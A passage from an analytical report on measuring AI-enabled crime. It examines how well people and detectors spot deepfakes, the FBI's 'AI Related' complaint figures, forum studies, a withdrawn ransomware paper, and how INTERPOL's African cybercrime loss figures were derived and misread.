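Cloned voices are a special case because the clone has to resemble a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60 per cent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that relatives may do better than strangers, because its listeners did not know the speakers and people have robust memories of voices they know well. If so, the victim's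 family may be better able than the detective to judge whether a recording is real.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real fraud by testing listeners on the opening lines of scam calls. The listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, and mistook AI voices for human ones as well as human voices for AI. The percentage means little with 22 participants and two human speakers, but their reasons are informative. Many relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices.

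Text gives an investigator even fewer signs of AI use. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6 per cent of AI-written false items and only 44.6 per cent of AI-written truthful ones. A warning seems to help. In one chatbot study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), people who knew they might be talking to a machine were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who didn't. Police, unlike most victims, usually know that AI may be involved. But after a five-minute conversation, participants in a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mistook GPT-4o's text for human writing 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and criminals now have better ones.

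Short training courses may not fix this. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Müller and Choong studied a game that showed players the correct answer after every round. Accuracy did rise, from 67 per cent in players' first five rounds to 71 per cent among those who had played more than 15, but some of this modest gain may come from weaker players giving up.

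Software does better in some tests and much worse in others. Müller and Choong's detector was right about 94.5 per cent of the time, but only 83.7 per cent on fakes from one of the newer families of voice generator. Detectors did far worse on fakes collected from social media and other real sources in 2024. Researchers often score detectors by the chance that they rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. On the 2024 collection, that score fell by about half for audio detectors, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

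Much of the problem is that detectors go out of date. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on older face-manipulation videos, and the best scored 69.7 per cent on the new clips. When they retrained one detector on clips from a single newer generator, it scored at least 93.1 per cent on clips from three of four commercial generators and about 70 per cent on those from the fourth. Retraining it on clips from two other generators brought little or no overall improvement. A police laboratory would therefore need to keep updating its software and testing it on new fakes.

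General-purpose AI models fail differently. The four that Tan and colleagues tested never called a genuine photograph fake in 800 decisions, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. A verdict of "fake" was therefore reliable in that test, but a verdict of "real" was very weak evidence that a photograph was genuine. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and records of a file's origin.

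### When labelling errors cancel out

Police can miss some AI-enabled crimes and wrongly label others, yet still report a total that is close to correct. Suppose they handle 1,000 cases, of which 100 involve AI. They recognise 30 of those and miss 70. They also wrongly label 90 of the other 900 cases as involving AI. They therefore report 120 AI cases, or 12 per cent, which is close to the true 10 per cent. But three-quarters of those 120 cases did not involve AI, so anyone who studied them to learn how criminals use it would mostly be reading about other crimes.

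Such a statistic is also bad at showing change. The table keeps the total at 1,000 cases and changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | True AI cases | Recognised | Wrongly labelled | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 90 | 12% |
| AI cases double | 200 | 60 | 80 | 14% |
| No AI cases at all | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Police wrongly label twice as many | 100 | 30 | 180 | 21% |

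Doubling AI-enabled crime adds two percentage points, while a rise in unfounded suspicion adds nine. Müller and Choong's comparison suggests that unfounded suspicion has grown among the public. If it has also grown among police officers, reports of AI-enabled crime would increase even without a change in criminals' methods.

Police can calculate the true share if they know both error rates. Let *r* be the reported share, *s* the share of AI cases that police recognise and *f* the share of other cases that they wrongly label. The true share is then (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), which in the example is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. Small errors in *f* change the result considerably. If police believed they wrongly labelled 9 per cent of other cases instead of 10, they would calculate a true share of 14 per cent, and at 11 per cent they would get 5.

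Police could measure the error rates by taking a random sample of solved cases in which they had seized the offender's devices and comparing the original labels with what the devices contained. Solved cases may differ from unsolved ones, so the correction would be rough. INTERPOL does not describe any such check.

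## Other measurements of criminal AI use

The most detailed count of AI in reported crime comes from the United States, where victims can file complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and labelled 22,364 of them, or 2.2 per cent, "AI Related". The labelled complaints accounted for 893 million of the 20.9 billion dollars in reported losses, or 4.3 per cent. INTERPOL's figure of 55 per cent for Africa in the same year is about 25 times the American share of complaints.

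### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's label means only that a complaint refers to AI. The victim may have recognised a deepfake, suspected a chatbot or repeated a claim from the fraudster's advertising. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so the figure does not show whether these complaints are becoming more common.

The share varies a great deal between types of crime.

| Type of crime | Complaints | AI-related | Share (calculated) |
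|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business e-mail compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

These differences probably reflect what victims can see more than what offenders do. Phishing comes last, although writing messages is one of the easiest uses of a chatbot. In business e-mail compromise, someone posing as an executive or supplier gets a firm to redirect a payment, and the accountant who pays cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the request.

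Investment fraud ranks first partly because fraudsters show their victims AI-made videos of celebrities and company heads. Some fraudsters also advertise AI trading, as CBEX did in Nigeria, and a complaint about such a scheme would mention AI even if the trading software never existed. The 2.2 per cent figure probably includes some crimes in which nobody used AI, and it leaves out many in which the offender used it.

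The FBI believes that it is missing much of the criminal use of AI. Victims reported losing 632 million dollars to investment fraud with a link to AI, but more than 8 billion to investment fraud as a whole, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. This may well be right, but it does not follow from those two numbers, because the gap would be just as large if most investment fraudsters had used no AI. The experiments in which people failed to recognise AI-made voices, pictures and text are better evidence.

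The breakdown by type of crime includes only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, presumably because many complaints have no listed type. The breakdown for all complaints has a similar gap. AI-related complaints make up 1.8 per cent of those with a listed type, so leaving out the rest hardly changes the result.

### What offenders write on forums

Offenders know whether they have used AI, and some discuss it online. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, an English-language forum on the anonymity network Tor. They collected 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and searched them for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT", the name of a chatbot sold to criminals. They found at least one of these terms in 1,102 of them, or 0.30 per cent.

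More than 60 per cent of the mentions came from the community about hacking, where 1.04 per cent of the content mentioned AI. The community about attacking banks produced three mentions in eight years and the one about money laundering produced five. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that fraudsters are taking up AI quickly but unevenly, mostly at the stage where they acquire tools and skills.

That conclusion treats talk about AI as a sign of its use, which could overstate or understate the use. A user who posts a news story about deepfakes adds to the count without having made one, and a money launderer who has a chatbot translate his messages has little reason to mention it. The list of expressions also leaves out the word "AI" alone, so a post recommending "an AI" for writing scam messages would not count. The 0.30 per cent also covers almost five years before the release of ChatGPT in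 November 2022, a period when hardly anyone on the forum wrote about AI. Even if only a quarter of the content dates from after the release, AI would come up in only about 1 per cent of that quarter.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), researchers connected with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, relied more on reading discussions than on counting them. They used a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025, but this is not a count of threads about AI, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

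The study found that forum members were very interested in AI but had much less success using it. They used it most in schemes that earn a little money many times over, such as filling websites with machine-written articles to collect advertising revenue, running fake social media accounts, and romance scams. One user described answering victims in real time with a cloned voice and, in a few cases, using a deepfake on video calls. For hacking, members mostly preferred ready-made scripts. AI coding tools saved time for people who could already program but gave beginners little help.

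Forum members were also very curious about chatbots sold for criminal use, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Hughes and colleagues extended the study to July 2026 and found one marked change. From January, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude on a large scale for programming, as legitimate software companies were doing. They mostly used it for ordinary coding for illegal businesses rather than to write attack software. This makes a high figure for "any use of AI" more plausible than it was in 2025, but does not imply that the crimes themselves have changed much.

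Automatic counts of AI use can be unreliable. In the same study, Hughes and colleagues had a language model sort the threads into categories, such as whether AI had helped the writer overcome an obstacle. The model chose the wrong category almost every time, and they did not use the resulting percentages.

Open forums reveal little about organised crime, because professional groups and scam centres have no need to discuss their methods where anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data offer little direct insight into the use of deepfakes against companies. They also considered whether successful users of AI might be keeping quiet, but argue that earlier innovations in cybercrime soon produced a trade in guides, tools and services, and that a major advance with AI should have done the same. This argument is reasonable for the forums but weaker for a gang that keeps its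 tools to itself, and some of the trade may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

INTERPOL has also used forum discussions as a measure. The only figure under "AI-Driven Crime" in its June 2026 announcement on Asia and the South Pacific is a 600 per cent increase in discussions of deepfakes between February and June 2024. These took place on criminal forums and on Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian offenders. INTERPOL did not give the number of discussions, so the increase could be from 10 to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000. On Dread, monthly mentions of AI rose roughly twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT but remained a very small part of the conversation.

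It is unclear whether INTERPOL asked the 18 countries in that survey how often they saw AI in their cases. Neither its announcement nor Insurance Journal's account of the report gives the share of cases that involved AI or the share of countries that saw such cases. Insurance Journal quotes the report as saying that advanced scams "increasingly involve AI-generated content". INTERPOL did report that 12 of the 18 countries (66.7 per cent) had adopted AI tools for law enforcement work such as digital forensics and detecting threats.

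### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A higher figure than INTERPOL's had already circulated in 2025, but it was discredited. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent, came from "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Two of its four authors worked with the cybersecurity centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

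Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack those groups carried out in 2024, for a total of 2,272. LockBit carried out 815 of them. Under this method, all 815 would count as AI-enabled even if one LockBit member had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

The evidence for the labels was thin. For four of the eight groups, the table of results cites general advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the attacks. FunkSec is the only group for which the title of the cited source describes AI as already in use. It carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6 per cent of the 2,811. (A longer list of groups elsewhere in the paper cites a Microsoft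 blog post and a collection on the software site GitHub.)

The total was wrong as well. Siegel and colleagues presented 2,811 as the number of all recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, but it is exactly the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in a later table, headed "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors". Those ten are the eight labelled groups plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The 80.83 per cent is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten, and it leaves out attacks by any other group. Siegel and colleagues had linked all ten to AI, and if they had counted all ten as AI-enabled, the result would have been 100 per cent.

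They also used the word AI very broadly. They gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks", although both spread by ordinary automation in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. They attributed LockBit's encryption of files at night and at weekends to AI models, although criminals could do the same by using a timer or waiting.

The figure spread well before anyone challenged it. *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* reports that MIT Sloan published a blog post entitled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

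Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to such attacks for a living, then publicly objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He also objected that it treated Emotet, malware he said had been gone for years, as driven by AI. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that firms investigating real incidents keep finding the same causes, chiefly stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, agreed and wrote that he had burst out laughing at the title.

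MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported. It also gave the blog post a more neutral title about AI's broader role in cyberattacks, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

INTERPOL's 55 per cent is a better number than Siegel and colleagues' figure, because officials in 36 countries answered a question about AI. But if it is a share of countries, anyone who reads it as a share of crimes mistakenly applies an answer about a whole country to its individual cases, much as Siegel and colleagues applied a label for a whole group to each of its attacks.

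### How each method is likely to err

Security companies' software can count malicious e-mails, but it usually cannot detect whether a person or AI wrote them. Siegel and colleagues stated that "AI-generated phishing emails" had increased by more than 1,000 per cent since 2022. They cited a press release from SlashNext, an e-mail security company, which announced a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing e-mails of all kinds since the launch of ChatGPT. Attributing the whole increase to AI assumes that nothing else changed, including the number of mailboxes the company was monitoring.

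| Method | Example | Result | Likely error as a measure of crimes involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' complaints | FBI, 2025 | 2.2% of complaints | Too low, although some mentions are mistaken |
| Forum posts | Sundriyal and colleagues, 2018 to January 2026 | 0.30% of posts and comments | Unknown, because talk is not use |
| Survey of officials | INTERPOL in Africa, 2025 | 55%, apparently of countries | Probably too high |
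| Labelling of criminal groups | Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | 80.83% of ten groups' attacks | Far too high |
| Company detections | SlashNext, from late 2022 | 1,265% more phishing e-mails | Too high if AI gets credit for the whole increase |

Estimates of AI use in ransomware depend heavily on the method. AI appears in 0.4 per cent of ransomware complaints to the FBI, while Siegel and colleagues put it in about 80 per cent of attacks. The FBI figure is low partly because a company that finds its files locked can rarely see how the attackers prepared. The other figure is high because Siegel and colleagues could count an attack as using AI without finding AI in it. The true share could be almost anywhere between the two.

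### A few per cent or half

There is a good case that official counts miss most hidden uses of AI, because victims cannot report what they do not notice and many never report at all. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a security trade press article, called the FBI's figure of 893 million dollars "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is certain to be a minimum only if every complaint that mentioned AI was right about it. Even then, it would not show how much higher the true figure is.

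Beaumont and Hutchins take the opposite view, that companies and institutions exaggerate. Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon. Their advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". Police agencies that seek money and training for cybercrime units have a similar incentive. Beaumont's evidence is limited, though, because investigators who find that attackers used a stolen password learn how the break-in began but not whether a chatbot helped write the ransom demand.

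Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Fraudsters could easily be using AI for incidental tasks, correcting and translating messages, in half of all online fraud, while it makes a real difference in only a small fraction of cases. The FBI's figure would then be far too low as a count of any AI use, though "half" would exaggerate what AI adds to crime.

Measurements based on individual crime reports give a share nearer a few per cent. The correction for labelling errors in the previous section gives an idea of how much higher the true share might be. If victims mention AI in one in five of the crimes that involve it, and never mention it by mistake, the true share among the FBI's complaints is 11 per cent. If 1 per cent of the other complaints also mention AI wrongly, the true share falls to about 6 per cent. For it to be 55 per cent, even with no mistaken mentions, victims would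 have to leave AI out of 24 in every 25 complaints about crimes that involved it. That is conceivable for phishing e-mails, but much less so for cloned voices and deepfake videos, which more victims come to suspect after losing their money.

None of these findings can be applied directly to Africa. The FBI's complaints come from a country with different payment systems and crime-reporting habits. The FBI's list of crime types also does not include mobile money fraud, which 35 of the 36 African countries in INTERPOL's survey reported.

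## Where the loss figures come from

The other half of INTERPOL's claim, that losses rose from 192 million to 484 million US dollars, uses totals from police operations that INTERPOL coordinated, not survey results. Operation Serengeti ran from 2 September to 31 October 2024 in 19 African countries. INTERPOL's announcement of the results, *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), reports more than 35,000 victims and nearly 193 million dollars in losses worldwide from these cases.

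Serengeti 2.0 followed between June and August 2025. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reported nearly 88,000 victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* put the losses at $484,965,199. CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* described this sum as losses from crimes that people caught up in the operation had allegedly committed. The operation ended in August, so the figure cannot be Africa's losses for the whole of 2025.

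### How the totals became Africa's losses

In October 2025 the World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025), the yearly report of a research project that had helped INTERPOL with both operations, printed the two totals side by side. It listed losses of 192,976,558 dollars and 35,224 victims for 2024, and losses of 484,965,199 dollars and 87,858 victims for 2025. The report credited INTERPOL and put the numbers under the names of the two operations, so readers could see where they came from.

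A few weeks later, Microsoft (2025) left out the names in a press release of 5 November for business leaders in Africa. It cited the Forum's report but wrote that "the total value of cybercrime" had surged from 192 million to 484 million dollars. In June 2026, INTERPOL (2026) printed the same two sums as Africa's reported losses from cybercrime and cited Microsoft in a footnote, so it had apparently taken its own figures from Microsoft after Microsoft had changed their meaning.

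The rounding supports this. INTERPOL originally rounded its totals correctly, to nearly 193 million dollars and nearly 88,000 victims. Microsoft cut off the last digits instead, which gave 192 million, 484 million, 35,000 and 87,000. INTERPOL's 2026 report has the same four numbers.

INTERPOL's footnote leads to Microsoft's global *Digital Defense Report 2025*, but the figures more likely come from the press release. Unless otherwise stated, the report covers the year to 30 June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and Serengeti 2.0 still had weeks to run at that point. The report's table of contents also lists no section on Africa. The figures may still appear somewhere in the report, but Microsoft did not measure these losses for either document.

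INTERPOL never attributed the entire $484 million to AI, but by August 2026 some publishers had. News Central ran the headline *Africa Loses $484 Million to AI-Driven Cybercrime*, and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database describes criminals' use of AI as "resulting in $484 million in losses". Even if AI had played a part in 55 per cent of cases, the other 45 per cent would have caused some of the losses.

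### What a police operation counts

The total for an operation depends on which cases the police pursue. INTERPOL wrote in 2024 that its analysts had helped to focus the work on "the most significant actors". That is sensible policing, but it means the large cases selected don't represent all cases. Eighteen African countries, a third of INTERPOL's African members, took part in Serengeti 2.0. Sixteen of them had also taken part in 2024. Algeria, Mozambique and Tunisia left, and Chad, Seychelles and the United Kingdom joined.

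The 484 million also leaves out some of INTERPOL's own recent work in Africa. It comes from Serengeti 2.0 alone, but INTERPOL's August 2026 press release listed three other operations: Contender 3.0, Sentinel and Red Card 2.0.

INTERPOL's total could leave out large losses from a single scheme. Nigerian investigators alleged that CBEX, a Nigerian platform that advertised an AI trading bot, took more than a billion dollars, which is over twice the losses INTERPOL gives for the whole continent. The lowest press estimate is 12 million dollars, which would barely change the total. An error as large as the gap between these two figures could exceed any real change in crime from one year to the next.

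The figures also do not show how much victims lost each year, because they are grouped by the year of the operation and INTERPOL did not publish when the losses occurred. If police uncovered a long-running fraud in July 2025, all of its losses would count towards 2025, even if victims had lost most of the money in 2024 or earlier.

The victims' locations are also uncertain. INTERPOL described the 2024 losses as worldwide, and one case involved an online casino in Angola whose operators mainly targeted Brazilians and Nigerians. Group-IB, a security company that assisted both operations, wrote that the nearly 88,000 victims in 2025 were spread "globally". Police in Ghana followed leads about a ransomware group called Bl00dy, which according to TRM Labs' *INTERPOL dismantles cybercrime and fraud networks across Africa in Operation Serengeti 2.0* has attacked schools, hospitals and public bodies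 around the world. The figure for Africa's losses could therefore include a ransom that a school in New York paid to a suspect in Ghana. It would exclude money that people in Africa lost to gangs elsewhere in the world, unless the operation targeted those gangs.

INTERPOL's announcements trace only part of the losses to specific cases. The 2024 announcement gives losses for four cases: a card fraud in Kenya (8.6 million dollars), a Ponzi scheme in Senegal (6 million), investment scams in Nigeria (300,000) and a marketing scam in Cameroon (150,000). These add up to about 15 million, or 8 per cent of the total, and INTERPOL did not explain the other 178 million in the announcement. For 2025, INTERPOL named two cases with losses, one of which is far larger than any of the others.

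### One fraud in Zambia

Zambian police broke up an investment scheme that had taken an estimated 300 million dollars from 65,000 people. Its operators advertised high returns on cryptocurrency and then told people to download several apps to invest. INTERPOL reported 15 arrests and said that investigators were still looking for collaborators abroad.

This fraud accounts for 62 per cent of the losses and 74 per cent of the victims in Serengeti 2.0. Subtracting it changes the comparison between the two years completely.

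| | Serengeti, 2024 | Serengeti 2.0, 2025 | 2025 without the Zambian fraud (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $192,976,558 | $484,965,199 | about $185 million |
| Victims | 35,224 | 87,858 | 22,858 |
| Loss per victim (calculated) | $5,479 | $5,520 | about $8,100 |

Losses rose by 292 million dollars between the two operations, less than the 300 million lost in the Zambian case. The other 2025 cases together cost slightly less than the 2024 cases and had about a third fewer victims.

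INTERPOL gives its total to the dollar, but the $300 million for the Zambian scheme is a round estimate. If the scheme took $290 million, losses from the other cases come to $195 million, just above the 2024 figure. It is therefore safer to say that those losses stayed about level than that they fell.

A fairer objection to the subtraction is that it removes the largest case from one year and leaves the other year untouched. The 178 million dollars that INTERPOL did not explain for Serengeti in 2024 may also include a large case. If one fraud accounted for 100 million of that, then without the largest case in each year, losses would have risen from 93 million to 185 million, and INTERPOL could still say that they had doubled. The subtraction shows that a single case can more than double the total, which makes the total useless as a measure of the trend, but it does not show that cybercrime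 stood still.

The date of the Zambian fraud matters just as much. If victims lost half of the 300 million dollars in 2024, and the totals were based on the date of the loss, the total would be 343 million dollars for 2024 and 335 million for 2025, so the increase would disappear without any counting error.

The average loss per victim barely changed, from 5,479 to 5,520 dollars, so almost all of the rise in losses came from an increase in the number of victims. AI could have helped criminals reach more people, but three-quarters of those counted in 2025 were victims of a single scheme. Outside that scheme, the average loss rose by nearly half. Scams may have become more convincing, but a different mix of cases would explain the rise at least as well, since a few companies wiring large payments to fraudsters can raise the average.

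### The evidence that AI drove the rise

The other cases stayed about level, so the claim that AI drove the increase depends mainly on whether AI drove the Zambian fraud. INTERPOL's August 2025 announcement of Serengeti 2.0 did not mention AI, even though it described the scheme's advertising and apps. AI had already come up in the announcement of the 2024 operation, in which the head of AFRIPOL, the African Union's body for police cooperation, named "AI-driven malware" among the emerging threats.

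A later account, INTERPOL's *Spotlight Cybercrime Impact*, again attributes the fraud to extensive advertising campaigns. The companies that helped the police did not mention AI either. Group-IB supplied intelligence on a cryptocurrency investment scam, and IT-Online reported that Kaspersky, another security company, had researched a cryptocurrency scheme for INTERPOL that tricked people into investing in a fake business. Security companies have good commercial reasons to mention AI, but Group-IB's omission adds no independent evidence because its paragraph on Zambia repeats INTERPOL's almost word for word.

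New Lines Magazine's *Inside Operation Serengeti 2.0 and Africa’s War on Cybercrime* gives the fullest description of the scheme. Young Zambians, some of them probably victims of trafficking, read from scripts in a call centre to steer people towards fake investment sites. The sites showed moving charts and growing balances but quietly blocked withdrawals. If this is accurate, the operators relied on cheap labour and ordinary web design.

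New Lines Magazine may have mixed up two or even three cases. It combines the investment fraud with a raid on a scam centre where police found 372 forged passports, while INTERPOL lists these as separate cases. It also places victims in Singapore, Peru and the United Arab Emirates, the same three countries as in an earlier Zambian case reported in Value the Markets' *22 Chinese nationals sentenced to long prison terms in Zambia*.

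None of this rules out AI. The "extensive advertising campaigns" could well have included AI-made videos of celebrities, as in some of the investment frauds reported to the FBI. INTERPOL, whose Africa desk coordinated the operation, may have unpublished information about the case, but it has offered no evidence that AI was involved. The sentence in its 2026 report attributing the growing number of victims partly to AI-facilitated scams has no footnote, and Microsoft's press release gives no cause for the rise.

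The report gives losses for some AI-related frauds. A deepfake video of a Ugandan public figure, for example, cost its victims more than 2 million dollars. An increase of 292 million dollars would equal the losses from up to about 146 frauds of that size.

Proof that the Zambian promoters used AI would not be enough to support INTERPOL's claim either, because they would presumably have attracted many of the same investors with ordinary advertisements. INTERPOL would need to list the largest cases in both operations with the loss in each, state how the offenders used AI, and estimate how much they would have taken without it. Listing the cases and losses should be fairly easy, because somebody must have added up the losses to arrive at 484,965,199 dollars.

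### Estimates for the whole continent

In the same paragraph as the 484 million, INTERPOL writes that cybercrime caused at least 5 billion dollars of direct economic damage across Africa in 2025, about ten times as much. It attributes this figure to "aggregated estimates", but its footnote cites only one source, a report by Serianu, a cybersecurity company in Nairobi.

Serianu surveyed 280 organisations, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025), and put losses at 230 million dollars in Kenya and 5 billion in Africa. Extending the results from 280 organisations to a continent of 1.5 billion people requires strong assumptions about everyone outside the survey, including households. CIO Africa's *Africa’s Digital Growth Outpacing Cybersecurity* gives the period as 2024/25. The report came out in November 2025, so INTERPOL was wrong to treat the sum as a total for the calendar year. Neither article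 explains INTERPOL's "at least", which turns an estimate into a minimum.

INTERPOL then compares the 5 billion dollars in losses with the 15.3 billion Africa spends on cybersecurity. It calls this an "imbalance" that reveals a strategic vulnerability, although spending is about three times the losses. Serianu used the same numbers to describe a "3:1 resilience ratio", meaning that Africa loses one dollar for every three it spends on protection.

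INTERPOL may have meant that 5 billion is a lot to lose after spending so much. But we can't tell from the ratio whether Africa spends too little, because that depends on how much damage the next dollar of spending would prevent. The 15.3 billion was well spent if it prevented 50 billion in losses, and much of it was wasted if it prevented only 2 billion, but the ratio would be 3 to 1 either way. The people who spend are also often not the people who lose money, since a bank can protect its servers well while its customers keep sending money to fraudsters.

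The 5 billion is also hard to reconcile with INTERPOL's estimate from a year earlier. Its 2025 edition put losses at over 3 billion dollars for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, as reported in TechAfrica News' *INTERPOL Warns of Sophisticated Cyber Threats Targeting Africa’s Key Sectors* (2025). Together, the figures imply that losses in a single year exceeded those of the previous six or so combined. It is much more likely that the two estimates measure different things than that losses rose so sharply.

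Six weeks later the same outlet, TechAfrica News, reported the $3 billion as an annual loss in *Cybercrime Costs Africa $3B Annually, INTERPOL Flags Legal Gaps* (2025). Spread evenly over the period, it would be roughly half a billion dollars a year. That is close to the $484 million total for Serengeti 2.0, but the agreement means little, because that total would have been $185 million if the Zambian police had made their arrests a few months later.

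| Estimate | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in Serengeti 2.0 | $0.48 billion | operation in 2025, dates of losses unknown |
| INTERPOL's 2025 edition | over $3 billion | 2019 to 2025 |
| Serianu, cited by INTERPOL | $5 billion | 2024/25 |
| Range attributed to INTERPOL by International Finance | $4 billion to $10 billion | each year |
| Study cited by ITWeb | $4.12 billion | 2021 |

The last two rows deserve little trust. ITWeb reported that cybercrime had cost Africa more than 10 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in 2021, "equating to roughly $4.12 billion". That would make Africa's GDP about $41 billion. CIO Africa puts it at $2.8 trillion, and 10 per cent of that is $280 billion. One of ITWeb's two figures must be wrong by a factor of nearly 70.

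International Finance rejected the 10 per cent figure as implausible and instead gave a range of 4 billion to 10 billion dollars a year, which it attributed to INTERPOL. It converted this to between 0.15 and 2.13 per cent of GDP. The lower percentage is about right for an economy of 2.8 trillion dollars, but 10 billion dollars would be 0.36 per cent, not 2.13. The article also gives a future year, 2034, as the date of a South African figure for the cost of data breaches.

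### National figures

National statistics may also leave out some losses. Nigerian financial institutions lost 52.26 billion naira to fraud in 2024, according to International Finance, or roughly 35 million dollars at that year's exchange rates. This is a small sum for Africa's most populous country. The figure covers what the institutions lost, so it may not include money that customers willingly sent to fake investment platforms. The alleged loss at CBEX alone was almost 30 times that total.

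Kenya's figures have the opposite problem. Adhiambo (2026) reported in *Online crime cases rise 4-fold to 12.5bn as cyber threats surge* that the country's statistics office counted 12.5 billion online crime incidents in 2025, up from 3.6 billion in 2024. That is more than 200 for every Kenyan. These are presumably detections by software, since people cannot have reported billions of crimes, although the article calls them "reported" cases. If each one were a crime and Serianu's estimate of Kenya's losses were right, the average loss per crime would be less than two US cents.

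The figures for Nigeria and Kenya cannot be added together or compared, because Nigeria's is an amount of money from one industry and Kenya's is a number of technical events. INTERPOL acknowledges that national data on losses are inconsistent, because countries use different methods and victims often do not report.

### What under-reporting does to the numbers

Reported losses are usually lower than real ones because victims do not always report them. Some are ashamed or do not expect the police to recover their money, and some never realise that they were deceived. Companies may worry about their reputation. A rise in reporting can therefore look like a rise in crime. If victims lost a billion dollars in each of two years, but reported 20 per cent of it in the first year and 50 per cent in the second, reported losses would rise from 200 million to 500 million dollars, much like INTERPOL's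 figures.

Reporting habits change. Senegal, for example, launched an online platform in 2025 for reporting offences against children. If it works well, reported offences will increase, and a reader of the statistics could easily mistake the increase in reporting for an increase in crime.

INTERPOL uses under-reporting to explain low numbers as well. It found little ransomware activity in Central Africa and concluded that this was probably "a result of underreporting rather than absence". That may be correct, but the count would be low whether victims stayed silent or attacks were rare. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as a check of company networks for past infections.

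Under-reporting affects the Serengeti totals differently, because police who seize a fraudster's customer database can find thousands of victims who never came forward. It seems unlikely that all 65,000 people in the Zambian case had gone to the police. The total for an operation can therefore include nearly every victim of one scheme and none of the victims of another, so a single correction for under-reporting, such as multiplying by five, could not turn it into an estimate for Africa.

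Loss figures can also be too high. Fake investment sites show customers balances that grow every day. A customer who paid in 1,000 dollars and saw a balance of 2,000 when the site closed may tell the police she lost 2,000, and the site's records would seem to confirm it. INTERPOL does not say whether the 300 million dollars in Zambia are deposits or balances, or whether it subtracted money the scheme had already paid back to early investors.

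Household surveys avoid some of these problems. Researchers ask a random sample of people whether they lost money to online crime in the past year, how much they paid and how much they got back, and whether they told the police. The answers give an estimate of total losses and of the share that victims report, and repeating the questions a year later shows whether either has changed. Large losses are rare, so the sample has to be big. People also forget or misdate what happened to them. Companies would need a separate survey.

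## Online scams and business e-mail fraud

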